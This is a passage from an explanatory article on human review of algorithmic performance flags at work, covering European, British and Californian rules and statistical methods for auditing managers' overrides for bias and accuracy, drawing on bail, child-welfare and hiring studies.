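Uber's team formally had the authority to reject a fraud signal, but that proves little about whether the review was real unless the reviewers were competent and looked at other evidence. Requiring two reviewers to agree is no safeguard if both simply accept the signal. An employer in Uber's position would have a stronger case if it recorded what each reviewer opened, how long the check took and which signals the team rejected. The ruling did not settle whether the drivers had committed fraud.

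### Other rules in Europe and Britain

The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further than Article 22. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Under its Article 10, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that causes equivalent harm. The platform must have enough staff to oversee its automated decisions, with the competence, training and authority to override them. It may not dismiss or discipline those staff for doing that job. At least every two years, it must also evaluate how its systems affect workers and involve their representatives in the evaluation.

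Article 11 entitles the worker to an explanation and a contact person. For serious decisions, such as a suspension, the platform must give her written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. She can also ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. These rights belong to people who work through digital platforms, such as drivers and couriers, so an ordinary warehouse picker cannot use them.

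The AI Act will reach more workplaces from December 2027, when it will start to treat AI that evaluates workers, or helps to decide on promotion or dismissal, as high-risk. The supplier must design such a system so that people can understand its limits and disregard or reverse its output. The employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A formula that only applies rules written by people, such as units divided by hours, will generally fall outside the Act.

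The European Commission scheduled a proposal for a Quality Jobs Act for the last quarter of 2026, and consulted employers and unions on algorithmic management while preparing it. The European Parliament had asked for EU-wide rules on the subject in December 2025. The Parliament and the member states would still have to approve any proposal, so employers have no duties under it yet.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened Britain's rules by replacing the country's version of Article 22, with effect from February 2026. An employer may now fully automate significant decisions, with tighter limits for sensitive information such as health data. It must tell the worker about the decision, let her respond, and provide human intervention and a way to contest the result. These safeguards do not apply if the decision had "meaningful human involvement". The Act doesn't spell out what makes involvement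 meaningful, though employers must consider how far profiling determined the decision.

The table sets the American and EU rules against what a reviewer needs.

| Reviewer's need | SB 947 | GDPR, with regulators' guidance | Platform Work Directive | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | Optional | All relevant data | Not specified | Not specified |
| Authority | Can block use of the output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
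| Time | Not specified | Not specified | Sufficient staff | Necessary support |
| Competence | Not specified | Yes | Yes, with training | Yes, with training |
| Protection from reprisal | Unclear | Not specified | Yes | Not specified |

SB 947 bans retaliation against employees who use their rights or help to enforce the law. It is uncertain whether that covers a manager who refuses to corroborate a score. Merchant (2026) reported in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* that in the same week Newsom vetoed a bill that would have protected nurses who challenge unsafe uses of AI in hospitals.

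### Too costly or too weak

Employers led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947, complaining that it applied to businesses of every size, regulated low-risk tools and exposed even the smallest employer to costly litigation over any mistake. The complaint about business size is fair, since the law has no minimum number of employees, but the one about litigation is weaker because workers cannot sue.

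Employers' best-known cost estimate, from an analysis publicised by CalChamber (2025), is for a version of SB 7. It puts the cost of extra personnel staff at $524 million or more a year, and possibly above $1 billion, assuming that 2% of workers would ask to see all the data that automated systems had collected about them. SB 947 entitles workers only to a description, and only after discipline or dismissal, so the estimate is of little use for judging the cost of the new law.

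If a real review takes 15 minutes, reviewing 60 flags a week takes 15 hours and costs $600 at $40 an hour. An employer can reduce that cost by flagging fewer people or by fixing the faults that cause wrong flags. Hurrying the reviewers enough to save much would bring back rubber-stamping.

Critics also objected to the exception for collective agreements. SB 7 had the same exception, and state senator Choi, in a letter asking for a veto of the bill (*Veto Request*, 2025), complained that unions could waive rules that everyone else had to follow.

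Unions sponsored SB 947, but Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, told CalMatters that "it should be a stronger bill". Annette Bernhardt, who studies workplace technology at the University of California, Berkeley, called the new laws a breakthrough but told Merchant that much remained to be done. The experiments lend their position some support, because a reviewer who works for the employer and sees only the software's data may add very little. An appeal would at least let the worker present their account to someone.

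Losing advance notice may matter as much as losing the appeal. A worker who knows what the software counts can report a fault or an unrecorded task on the day it happens, while the reviewer can still check the evidence. Warehouse workers in California keep some of this protection because SB 947 does not displace the state's quota law. Under SB 947, a call-centre agent whose employer scores her calls for sentiment may not receive notice of the system until she is disciplined.

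## Auditing overrides for unequal treatment

To find out whether managers excuse some groups of workers more readily than others, the employer has to count overrides across many flags. Even a careful review of one picker's warning cannot show this. Suppose the warehouse's log for one year holds 600 flags, and an auditor sorts them by whether the worker belongs to group A or group B. The groups could be men and women, two ethnic groups, or older and younger staff.

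| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 400 | 200 |
| Requests for an override | 200 (50% of flags) | 72 (36% of flags) |
| Overrides | 120 (60% of requests) | 36 (50% of requests) |
| Override rate | 30% | 18% |

For simplicity, every override in this log followed a request. At group A's rate, group B would have had 60 overrides instead of 36.

### The size of the gap and the role of chance

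The simplest measure divides the lower override rate by the higher one. Here 18% divided by 30% is 0.60, so a flagged worker in group B was 60% as likely to get an override. The ratio measures the size of the gap but doesn't account for how many flags it is based on.

A z-score does. It divides the gap by the amount that chance would typically produce if managers treated both groups alike, using the overall override rate of 26%:

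$$z = \frac{0.30 - 0.18}{\sqrt{0.26 \times 0.74 \times \left(\frac{1}{400} + \frac{1}{200}\right)}} = \frac{0.12}{0.038} \approx 3.2$$

Auditors usually start to doubt that a gap is due to chance when z passes about 2. Chance alone would produce a gap with a z of 3.2 or more, in either direction, in about one log in 600.

The ratio and z can disagree. With the same percentages but only 100 and 50 flags, the ratio is still 0.60, but z falls to 1.6. For an employer with 40,000 and 20,000 flags, override rates of 26.5% and 25.5% would give a z of 2.6, though few workers would notice a gap of one percentage point.

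The formula also assumes that every flag is a separate decision. If the flags came in pairs, for example because a broken scanner distorted a worker's scores two weeks in a row, and the manager always made the same decision for both weeks, the log would hold only 300 separate decisions and z would be 2.2. An auditor should therefore check how many different people and incidents the 600 flags represent.

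### The four-fifths rule

American employers often compare such a ratio with 0.80, a threshold from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under this four-fifths rule, the agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Adverse impact occurs when a seemingly neutral practice works against one group. The Guidelines cover hiring, promotion and other employment decisions, according to the law firm Seyfarth.

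A ratio of 0.60 is well below the 0.80 threshold, but it doesn't prove discrimination. The rule is a rough test for deciding which practices deserve a closer look, and an employer can still defend a practice that the job requires. A ratio above 0.80 doesn't rule out discrimination either. Under the Guidelines, a smaller gap can still matter, and a larger one may not count if it rests on too few cases. A manager who deliberately refuses people because of their race or sex breaks the law whatever the ratio is.

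The rule is also awkward to apply to overrides because the result depends on which outcome the employer counts. Managers enforced 70% of group A's flags and 82% of group B's. The ratio of those rates is 0.85, which appears to pass, although it describes the same 600 decisions. The z-score is 3.2 either way. An employer should choose which outcome to count before seeing the results.

The rule may soon lose its official backing because the EEOC intends to withdraw its interpretive part of the Guidelines. In July 2026 the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The Justice Department argued in June that the Guidelines' approach to adverse impact conflicts with Title VII, the employment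 part of the 1964 Civil Rights Act. The federal government's personnel office then removed the Guidelines from its hiring regulations, a change with limited effect on private employers, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*.

Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, takes the opposite view of the law in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She argues that the Act itself protects workers from practices with an unjustified adverse impact, including uses of AI. Withdrawing an agency's guidelines does not repeal the statute, so employers still have a legal reason to look for such gaps.

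### Asking and granting

A worker in group B can miss an override because she never asks or because the manager refuses. Her group's override rate is the product of two rates:

$$0.36 \times 0.50 = 0.18 \qquad \text{and for group A} \qquad 0.50 \times 0.60 = 0.30$$

The difference in how often the two groups asked for overrides accounts for either 7 or 8.4 points of the 12-point gap, depending on the order of the calculation. If group B had asked as often as group A and managers had still granted half of its requests, its override rate would have been 25%. This attributes 7 points to asking and the other 5 to granting. If managers had instead granted 60% of group B's requests and it had asked no more often than it did, its rate would have been 21.6%. This attributes 3.6 points to granting and 8.4 to asking.

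The result depends on which rate the auditor changes first, because the extra requests account for more of the gap if managers grant 60% of them than if they grant 50%. Neither order is more correct, so the auditor should report that the difference in request rates explains between 7 and 8.4 points of the 12-point gap.

The evidence for a difference in asking is also stronger. Tested alone, that difference has a z of about 3.2. The difference in granting has a z of only 1.5, because it rests on 272 requests, and could easily be due to chance. Training managers to judge requests fairly might therefore do little for group B, and would close at most 5 of the 12 points even if it fully succeeded.

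A better remedy is to make overrides depend less on workers asking for them. The software could message every flagged picker, list any recorded faults on her scanner, and ask whether anything else went wrong. Managers could check the repair log for every flag, including those that nobody disputed.

Some employees may be less likely than others to ask for an override, and research on annual reviews suggests one reason. In a 2025 study of a multinational financial firm by Iris Bohnet, Oliver Hauser and Ariella Kristal, summarised by Harvard Kennedy School, employees rated themselves before their managers rated them. Women gave themselves lower ratings than men did, and women of colour gave themselves the lowest. Someone who hesitates to claim a high rating may also hesitate to dispute a low score, although the study did not test that.

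In 2016 a software fault hid the self-ratings from managers, who then gave lower ratings on average. The gaps between groups hardly changed, apparently because managers relied on the previous year's ratings instead. Among newcomers, who had no earlier ratings, women of colour did notably better and matched white women and men. An employer that removes the need to ask might therefore also hide a picker's old warnings until the manager has examined the new flag.

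The split between stages is only arithmetic, and the stages may influence each other. If workers in group B have learned that managers refuse them, they will stop asking, and the gap will appear in the log as a difference in asking even though refusals caused it. Managers may also record spoken requests from group A but forget to record those from group B. If people in group B ask only when their case is very strong, a fair manager should grant a larger share of their requests than of group A's, so equal grant rates would be a sign of bias.

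### Check the flags first

These figures cover only what happens after a score is flagged, so they miss any unfairness before that point. Suppose group A's 400 flags came from 8,000 weekly scores and group B's 200 came from 2,500. The software would have flagged 5% of group A's scores and 8% of group B's.

Suppose also that both groups actually fell short in 4% of weeks, and that group B's extra flags came from old scanners in the part of the building where most of its members work.

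| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly scores | 8,000 | 2,500 |
| Sound flags | 320 | 100 |
| Wrong flags | 80 | 100 |
| Overrides | 120 | 36 |

Group A received more overrides than it had wrong flags, while managers enforced at least 64 of group B's 100 wrong flags. If managers had overridden 26% of flags in each group, an auditor who looked only at override rates would have found no problem, even though group B would have had only 52 overrides for its 100 wrong flags.

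A higher flag rate can also be accurate. If group B includes most of the new recruits, who are still slow, managers have no reason to override its flags more often than group A's. Because the scores themselves are in doubt, the auditor needs other evidence to tell which explanation is right, such as scanner faults per hour, time spent in difficult aisles and length of service for each group.

### Comparing like with like

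Managers may have good reasons to treat the two groups' flags differently. Perhaps group A's scores were mostly just below 85%, where a small correction would lift them over the threshold. The auditor can test whether such reasons explain the difference by comparing flags in the same score band, with the same reason for the request, or reviewed by the same manager.

A simple way to do so is to work out how many overrides group B would have received if each set of flags had been shared evenly:

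$$\text{expected overrides for B} = \text{all overrides in the set} \times \frac{\text{B's flags in the set}}{\text{all flags in the set}}$$

For the whole log, this gives 156 × 200/600, or 52. Group B received 36, which is 16 fewer. The auditor then repeats the calculation within each score band, reason or manager, adds up the results, and uses the Mantel–Haenszel test to check whether chance could explain the remaining shortfall.

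Suppose the managers on each shift apply one standard to everybody, but the day shift is three times as generous:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Day shift | 108 of 300 flags (36%) | 18 of 50 flags (36%) |
| Night shift | 12 of 100 flags (12%) | 18 of 150 flags (12%) |

These figures add up to the same 120 and 36 overrides. Within each shift, group B received exactly the 18 overrides expected, so the shortfall of 16 disappears. No manager favours either group, but group B still receives far fewer overrides because most of its flags arise at night. The remedy is to agree on one standard for both shifts and to ask why group B works so many nights.

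In June 2011, Kentucky began recommending that judges set no money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Judges had already been receiving the scores, and they remained free to ignore the recommendation. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that the recommendation raised the share of defendants given no money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 for Black defendants. Before the change, judges had treated low- and moderate-risk defendants of both races about equally.

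When Albright then accounted for differences in how individual judges responded to the recommendation, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Most of it had arisen because judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less often for everyone. Fewer than 5% of defendants are Black in over half of Kentucky's counties, but more than 30% are in a handful, so differences between judges showed up as a racial difference.

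Albright suggests that a recommendation protects elected judges from blame if a released defendant commits a crime, and that it protects them less in racially mixed counties. The link with race is uncertain, because it loses statistical significance once the analysis controls for how rural a county is. A revised version, Albright (2025), lowers the estimated effect of the recommendation in borderline cases from 50% to between 30% and 40%, and its abstract and conclusion no longer report a difference between Black and white defendants. Shift managers aren't elected, but they may also differ in how much blame they expect for leniency.

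### When a control hides bias

A comparison within the same manager would have missed most of the Kentucky gap, and the other controls can mislead too.

Comparing override rates within each reason code can miss bias, because the manager chooses the code. Suppose 40 workers in each of two groups report a scanner fault, and none of them has a repair ticket. In group A, the manager believes 30 workers, records "equipment fault" and grants their overrides. He records the other ten as "unsupported" and refuses them. In group B, he believes ten and refuses 30. Within each code he has treated the groups identically, since he granted every "equipment fault" claim and refused every "unsupported" one. The auditor should instead group the claims by the reason each worker gave when requesting the override.

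Comparing override rates within score bands fails when the score is unfair to one group. If women do more of the training that the software doesn't count, a woman's 82% may stand for better work than a man's 82%. Equal override rates at 82% would then leave more women with warnings they don't deserve. Past warnings are an even worse control if the same managers issued them.

Before using a control variable, the auditor should ask who or what determined it, and whether the unfairness being audited could have affected it. Publishing the gap between groups with and without each control helps. A gap that disappears only after the auditor controls for managers' own judgements still needs explaining.

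### The trap of small numbers

Controlling for too many factors also leaves too few cases in each group to compare. For example, sorting 600 flags by three score bands, five reasons and 50 managers would create 750 groups.

With 50 managers, the average manager has 12 flags in the year. At the overall rate of 26% he would be expected to override about three of them, so six looks suspicious. But a perfectly ordinary manager will make six or more overrides about 6.5% of the time:

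$$P(\text{6 or more of 12}) = \sum_{k=6}^{12} \binom{12}{k}\, 0.26^k\, 0.74^{12-k} \approx 0.065$$

About three of the 50 managers will look unusually lenient by luck alone, and there is a 96% chance that at least one will. Another one or two will probably have made no overrides.

Comparing one manager's override rates across groups is even less reliable. If four of the 12 flags are for people in group B, a manager who overrides 26% of flags regardless of group has a 30% chance of overriding none of those four.

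An employer that wants to identify individual managers should combine several years of data or set a much higher threshold. Fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary managers with 12 flags would make nine or more overrides by chance. Even then, the number is only a reason to read the manager's files, because the overrides may be explained by something like a conveyor that kept stopping in his aisle.

### When discretion narrows a gap

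Staff who override an algorithm can also reduce inequality. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues reported in 2022 that if Allegheny County had relied only on its risk-scoring tool for child protection, the shares of Black and white children investigated would have differed by 20 percentage points. When staff made the decisions with the tool's help, the gap was 9 points.

The county then pointed out errors in the data. With corrected records, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, obtained these results:

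| Share of reported children investigated | Black | White | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Tool alone (calculated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The main finding still holds, but the top row changes how it should be interpreted. The gap in staff decisions was about 8 points before they had the tool and 7 afterwards. Staff seem to have kept the software from widening the gap, but they did little to narrow it.

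Before the correction, the tool alone had looked 4.5 points more accurate than staff, but on the new data it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues now draw no conclusion about which is better, so it is unknown whether the smaller gap came with lower accuracy. An employer should expect its own audit to be just as sensitive to which records it leaves out, and should set the rules for excluding records beforehand.

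*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, an earlier analysis of the same county, looked for racial differences in how willing staff were to follow the tool. It found none that would compound past injustice.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides stronger evidence because it reports a randomised trial. In another American child-protection agency, teams deciding on 4,681 reported families could consult a risk score for a randomly chosen subset, and were free to ignore it. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children in families whose scores were available. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income roughly halved, although none of those reductions was statistically significant by the usual standard.

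Teams with the score also investigated fewer of the Black children it rated as low-risk, bringing these children's investigation rate into line with that of other low-risk children. Only 4% of the children were Black, so Grimon and Mills urge caution about that finding. Their simulations suggest that following the score automatically would have been worse for Hispanic and low-income children than letting staff decide.

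When people have discretion, the software's score does not always affect the outcome. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) randomly varied which of two equally accurate models supplied the score shown beside 19,545 college applications. The models put over 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, but a more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. Those scores had no automatic consequence, whereas a warehouse flag becomes a warning unless somebody intervenes.

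Overrides widened the racial gap in Kentucky and narrowed it in Allegheny County, and differences in the software account for much of that contrast. If Kentucky's judges had followed every recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail. The actual gap was 9.3 points. Allegheny's tool would have produced a gap of 17.9 points, which staff reduced to 7.1. The gaps after human decisions were broadly similar in the two places, even though the gaps in the software's recommendations were very different.

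An employer can make the same comparison by calculating what would have happened with no overrides. In the warehouse, group B would have received warnings in 8% of its weeks and group A in 5%, a ratio of 1.6. After the overrides, the figures are 6.6% and 3.5%, a ratio of nearly 1.9. Managers spared both groups some warnings but made the inequality between them worse.

### Making managers answer for the pattern

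The best-known evidence that accountability reduces unequal treatment concerns pay. In *Accounting for the Gap* (2015), Emilio Castilla studied almost 9,000 employees of a large private company. Women, ethnic minorities and employees born outside the United States received smaller rewards than US-born white men with the same performance rating, in the same job and unit, under the same manager. For women the difference was about 0.4% of salary in a year, which is small but can build up over time.

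In 2004 the company began requiring senior managers to justify briefly the reward they gave each employee, and it let a new committee change their decisions, according to a summary of MIT Sloan Management Review's *Achieving Meritocracy in the Workplace* (2016). The committee also reported to executives on how pay matched ratings across the company. Afterwards the gaps shrank, and the summary describes those that remained as negligible.

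That conclusion may be too confident. A direct comparison of the two periods did find a significant change across the groups as a whole. But among employees whose managers worked there both before and after the reform, the estimated gap for women fell only from 0.4% to 0.3%, and the later estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero or from the original gap. The company also introduced all the changes at once, and the study had no similar firm for comparison, so it cannot separate the effect of the written reasons from that of the committee or of other changes at the time. Because the study compares people with equal ratings, it cannot detect bias in the ratings themselves.

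Castilla's later advice is consistent with separating requests for overrides from approvals. According to the business news site Quartz, he argues that workshops and similar fixes have limited effect because companies adopt them before identifying their particular problem. He recommends auditing the decisions a company already makes. He and Aruna Ranganathan also found that managers within one company define merit differently, often by the qualities that got them promoted. Managers who have never compared their standards could differ over overrides in the same way, as the day and night shifts do.

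The equivalent reform for overrides would give a committee the yearly figures by group and the power to reopen cases. Managers already record their reasons, so most of the extra work is counting. The committee needs to know each worker's group, but the employer should keep that information out of the override log because managers don't need it to decide on a flag.

The committee should ask managers to explain a gap rather than simply order them to close it. Managers could bring group A down to 18% by refusing 48 of its 120 overrides, which would equalise the rates without sparing anyone in group B a warning. They could also start overriding valid flags in group B. In the United States, deciding a case by a worker's race or sex to improve the figures can be illegal discrimination. Sending every flagged worker the same message about faults carries no such risk, and it addresses the stage where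 most of this gap arose.

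## Auditing whether overrides were right

Managers who override the same share of flags in groups A and B could still be wrong equally often about both. To find out whether they were right, an auditor needs to know which flags were correct, and the log seldom contains that information.

### Why later results mislead

The results of the workers a manager keeps don't alone show whether he chose well, because nobody knows how the workers he dismissed would have done. Suppose the software flags 20 pickers for dismissal, and the manager overrides ten of the flags and dismisses the other ten pickers. Seven of those he keeps then meet their targets for six months, so he seems to have been right 70% of the time. If eight of the ten he dismissed would also have met their targets, he kept the weaker group, and the employer could have expected better results from choosing ten at random.

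Past decisions can hide the true outcome for some people, a problem that De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) call selective labels in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*. The problem is worse when the decision-maker has private information, because the people he dismissed may differ from those he kept in ways that no record shows. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers only partial answers for that case. It gives a single figure only under the assumption that, among people with the same records, missing outcomes are the same on average as observed ones.

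A warning leaves the outcome visible but may change it. The picker may speed up in response, or resent the warning and leave. A reprieve can also affect later performance. At the Chinese manufacturer that overruled its own ranking, departments that escaped a pay cut did better the next month, and the researchers thought the reprieve itself was part of the reason. A good month after an override is therefore weak evidence that the worker deserved the override.

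Later scores are not enough to show whether an override was right, because they come from the metric in dispute. An old scanner that lowers a picker's score in March will probably lower it in April, and the second low score will seem to confirm the first. Researchers call a systematic error in the outcome measure label bias. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* gives the example of arrests, which differ from actual offending in ways that are not random. Random errors tend to cancel out over many cases, but a bad scanner's errors do not, because they all lower the score. The auditor needs either an outcome that the software does not compute or new evidence about the disputed week.

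### Managers who make many exceptions

One solution is to compare managers instead of individual decisions. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms had introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could override its ratings. After testing began, 445 managers hired about 91,000 people from 400,000 applicants.

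An exception occurs when a manager hires a yellow applicant and leaves a green one unhired, or hires a red one and leaves a yellow or green one. Some managers have more opportunities for this than others, so the researchers divided the number of exceptions by the largest number possible:

$$\text{exception rate} = \frac{Y_h\,G_n + R_h\,(G_n + Y_n)}{\text{maximum possible}}$$

Suppose three applicants rated green and two rated yellow, the lower rating, apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. Hiring a yellow over the two remaining greens counts as two exceptions. The most possible was six, from hiring both yellows over all three greens, so the manager's exception rate is two out of six, or 33%. The average in the study was 22%.

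The firms cared how long workers stayed because they paid for weeks of training, and half of the recorded departures came within 99 days. If managers overrode the test only when they knew something useful, those who did so more often should have hired people who stayed at least as long as other managers' hires. If they acted on bias or mistaken impressions, their hires should have left sooner.

Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation (about ten percentage points) higher than that of colleagues at the same location with similar applicants hired people who stayed about 6% less time. Introducing the test had lengthened stays by about a quarter on average, but by much less at locations where managers made many exceptions.

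Hoffman and colleagues rely on two assumptions. The first is that exceptions reflect managers' choices. The data did not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant because every green applicant had turned him down would wrongly appear to have ignored the test. The second is that the green applicants available to different managers were equally good in ways the test did not measure. A manager whose green applicants were unusually weak in those ways would be right to pass them over.

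The researchers could check both assumptions only in part. The result held when they looked only at cases with at least as many greens as vacancies, where a manager was less likely to have run out of greens. They also followed passed-over applicants who started in a later month. Greens who had lost out to a red stayed about 14% longer than the red did, and yellows who had lost out to a red stayed about 12% longer. Greens who had lost out to a yellow stayed about 4% longer, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

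Hourly output data for 62,427 workers at six of the firms showed no sign that managers had accepted shorter length of service in exchange for faster workers, though the estimates were imprecise.

These results suggest that many exceptions resulted from bias or error. They do not show that the typical exception was a mistake, or that every manager would have done better by following the test. Comparing managers cannot establish whether either is true, because even the most cautious managers made some exceptions.

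### Each judge against the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares each of 62 bail judges with the algorithm that advised them. The judges decided 37,855 cases in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between October 2016 and March 2020. When choosing which defendants to release before trial, they could by law consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. The algorithm scored that risk and recommended release or detention, and the judges overrode it in 18% of cases.

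A strict judge can keep misconduct low by releasing hardly anyone, so a fair comparison has to hold leniency constant. The researchers asked how much misconduct would have occurred if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as the judge did, starting with the lowest scores:

$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{\text{alg}}(R_j)$$

Here $R_j$ is the share of defendants that judge $j$ releases, $M_j$ is the misconduct rate among them, and $M_{\text{alg}}(R_j)$ is the rate the algorithm would have had if it released the same share. A judge who overrides the algorithm only because she is more lenient still releases people in the algorithm's order, so her $\Delta_j$ is zero. $\Delta_j$ is positive if a judge chooses whom to release less well than the algorithm, and negative if she chooses better.

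$M_{\text{alg}}$ is hard to estimate because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judges detained, and no one can observe whether those people would have missed court. The estimated share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranges from 0% to 98%, depending on whether all or none of them are assumed to have appeared.

A better estimate was possible because judges worked in rotating shifts, which made their assignment close to random among defendants arrested at the same time and place. Different judges therefore saw similar defendants but released different shares of them.

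Based on defendants' scores, the algorithm recommended release for 84.5% of them. The researchers estimated that 13.8% of this group would commit misconduct if a judge freed everyone in it. They compared the share of the group each judge released with the misconduct rate among those released, fitted a straight line through the results, and extended it to a 100% release rate. In a hypothetical example, one judge frees 80% of the group and 15.0% of those she frees commit misconduct, while another frees 90% and 14.4% do. A line through these two points also reaches 13.8% at full release. Many of the real judges released nearly everyone in the group, so the researchers did not have to extend the line far.

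Repeating the procedure at other score cutoffs gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at every level of leniency among the judges. A judge who frees 84.5% of defendants and has a misconduct rate of 16.2% does 2.4 percentage points worse than the algorithm does at the same release rate.

The judges' average misconduct rate was also 2.4 points higher, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. An estimated 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, but that figure is much less certain, with a margin of error of about 28 points. Angelova and colleagues reported the same 90–10 split when the *Review of Economic Studies* published the paper in September 2025.

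The stronger and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, in similar cases, and used the information behind its score in much the same way. They differed in how they used other information. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the stronger ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and less to race. Court records showed that the weaker judges were more reluctant to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicted misconduct well.

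The weaker judges also overreacted to shocking cases. After a hearing about someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for the unrelated defendants who came next fell by 5.6 percentage points. The stronger judges' release rate hardly changed.

The finding that most judges did worse held up under many checks, including other definitions of misconduct and other ways of extending the line. The account of what the better judges attended to is less secure, because the researchers used noisy estimates to sort judges into stronger and weaker groups and had only 28 survey answers.

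### What carries over to performance scores

The 90% figure is a poor guide to how shift managers would perform. The bail judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, and the managers in the hiring study generally did not supervise the people they chose. A shift manager sees a picker every day, so he may have both better information and stronger feelings about her.

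A performance score measures past work, while hiring tests and bail scores predict future behavior. If a warehouse picker's scanner broke on 11 March, her manager was right to correct her score even if she works badly in April. Later results are a sensible test only of decisions about the future, such as whether to dismiss someone.

Auditors can still compare decisions at the same level of leniency. They need to, because a manager who overrides half of his flags will catch more wrong ones than a colleague who overrides a tenth, even if he chooses them at random. If a manager overrides 26% of his flags, the auditor can compare his choices with those of a simple rule that overrides the 26% closest to the threshold. If an independent review supports 80% of the manager's overrides but only 50% of the rule's, his knowledge is helping him choose better than the rule.

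Few warehouses have anything like random assignment, because each manager handles the flags on his own shift. An employer could create it for dismissals by sending each case to a randomly chosen personnel officer, but would still need many cases. The bail study had about 610 per judge, and its estimates were too imprecise to identify each judge's performance. A manager who reviews 12 flags a year will never have enough cases for this kind of estimate.

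Managers who made more exceptions did worse in the hiring study, but judges who overrode more often did no worse in the bail study. Instead of counting overrides, an auditor could look for the overreaction seen among the weaker judges, for example by checking whether a manager refuses more requests in the weeks after he catches one picker in a lie.

### Reviewing the same week again

For a corrective override, the most direct test is to have somebody else examine the disputed week without knowing what the manager decided.

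Knowing the earlier decision makes people more likely to agree with it. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used data on 1.1 million women in England whose mammograms two specialists had read. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for more tests after her first screening, the second agreed in an estimated 75% of cases if the first decision was visible and 70% if it was hidden. When the first reader saw no reason for a recall, hiding the decision made no difference. Most screening centres either always hid the first decision or never did, so other differences between centres could explain part of the gap.

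To hide the manager's decision from reviewers, the auditor should collect the same material for every case, such as the scan log, repair tickets, the rota, scans from nearby workers and the picker's own account. Otherwise a reviewer could guess the decision from how much the file contains, because an override usually comes with a repair ticket and an explanation, while the file for an upheld flag may contain only a score. The auditor should then shuffle the cases and remove the manager's name and reasons, the new score and the outcome.

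A single blind reviewer will also make mistakes. *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015), by England's exam regulator, Ofqual, tested several ways of reviewing disputed exam papers. Thirty-two senior examiners re-marked papers under each procedure, and their marks were compared with an estimate of each paper's true mark. Of the original marks, 74% were within two marks of that estimate. This rose to 86% under the most accurate procedure, in which two examiners marked the paper separately without seeing the original mark and then settled their differences. An examiner who could see the original marking came second. One blind examiner working alone did less well, apparently because of new errors the examiner introduced.

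Ofqual estimated the true mark by averaging the blind marks, which probably made the procedures that used them look more accurate than they were. Even so, a single blind examiner was less accurate than one who could see the original marking, presumably because the earlier marker's notes helped the reviewer notice things he would otherwise have missed.

A reviewer deciding one picker's appeal may benefit from seeing the manager's reasons. An auditor measuring how often managers are wrong should at first hide those reasons from reviewers, so that they judge independently. The auditor can have two reviewers record their findings and reconcile them before showing them what the manager did.

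Reviewers need a standard for calling an override an error. Ofqual's examiners were supposed to change a mark only if it could not be justified, and the same test suits an override. If the evidence shows that a scanner was down for between one and two hours, a manager who entered an hour and a half has not made an error, even if the reviewers would have entered an hour and a quarter. An override with no evidence behind it is unsupported but not necessarily wrong, since the manager may have seen something that nobody recorded.

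### Sampling both kinds of decision

The auditor should sample upheld flags as well as overrides. American unemployment insurance is audited in a similar way. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*, each state draws separate random samples of paid and denied claims, and investigators reconstruct each case. The programme's data on payments go back to 1988, but it began to investigate denials only in August 2001. Until then, it could not measure how often states wrongly denied claims.

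The warehouse's one-year log holds 156 overrides and 444 upheld flags. Suppose for now that all the overrides were corrective. The auditor draws 50 cases at random from each group, and the reviewers find these errors:

| | Overrides | Upheld flags |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in the log | 156 | 444 |
| Cases reviewed | 50 | 50 |
| Errors found | 10 (20%) | 6 (12%) |
| Estimated errors in the whole log | 31 | 53 |
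| 95% interval | 18 to 52 | 25 to 106 |

The estimates apply each error rate to the whole group:

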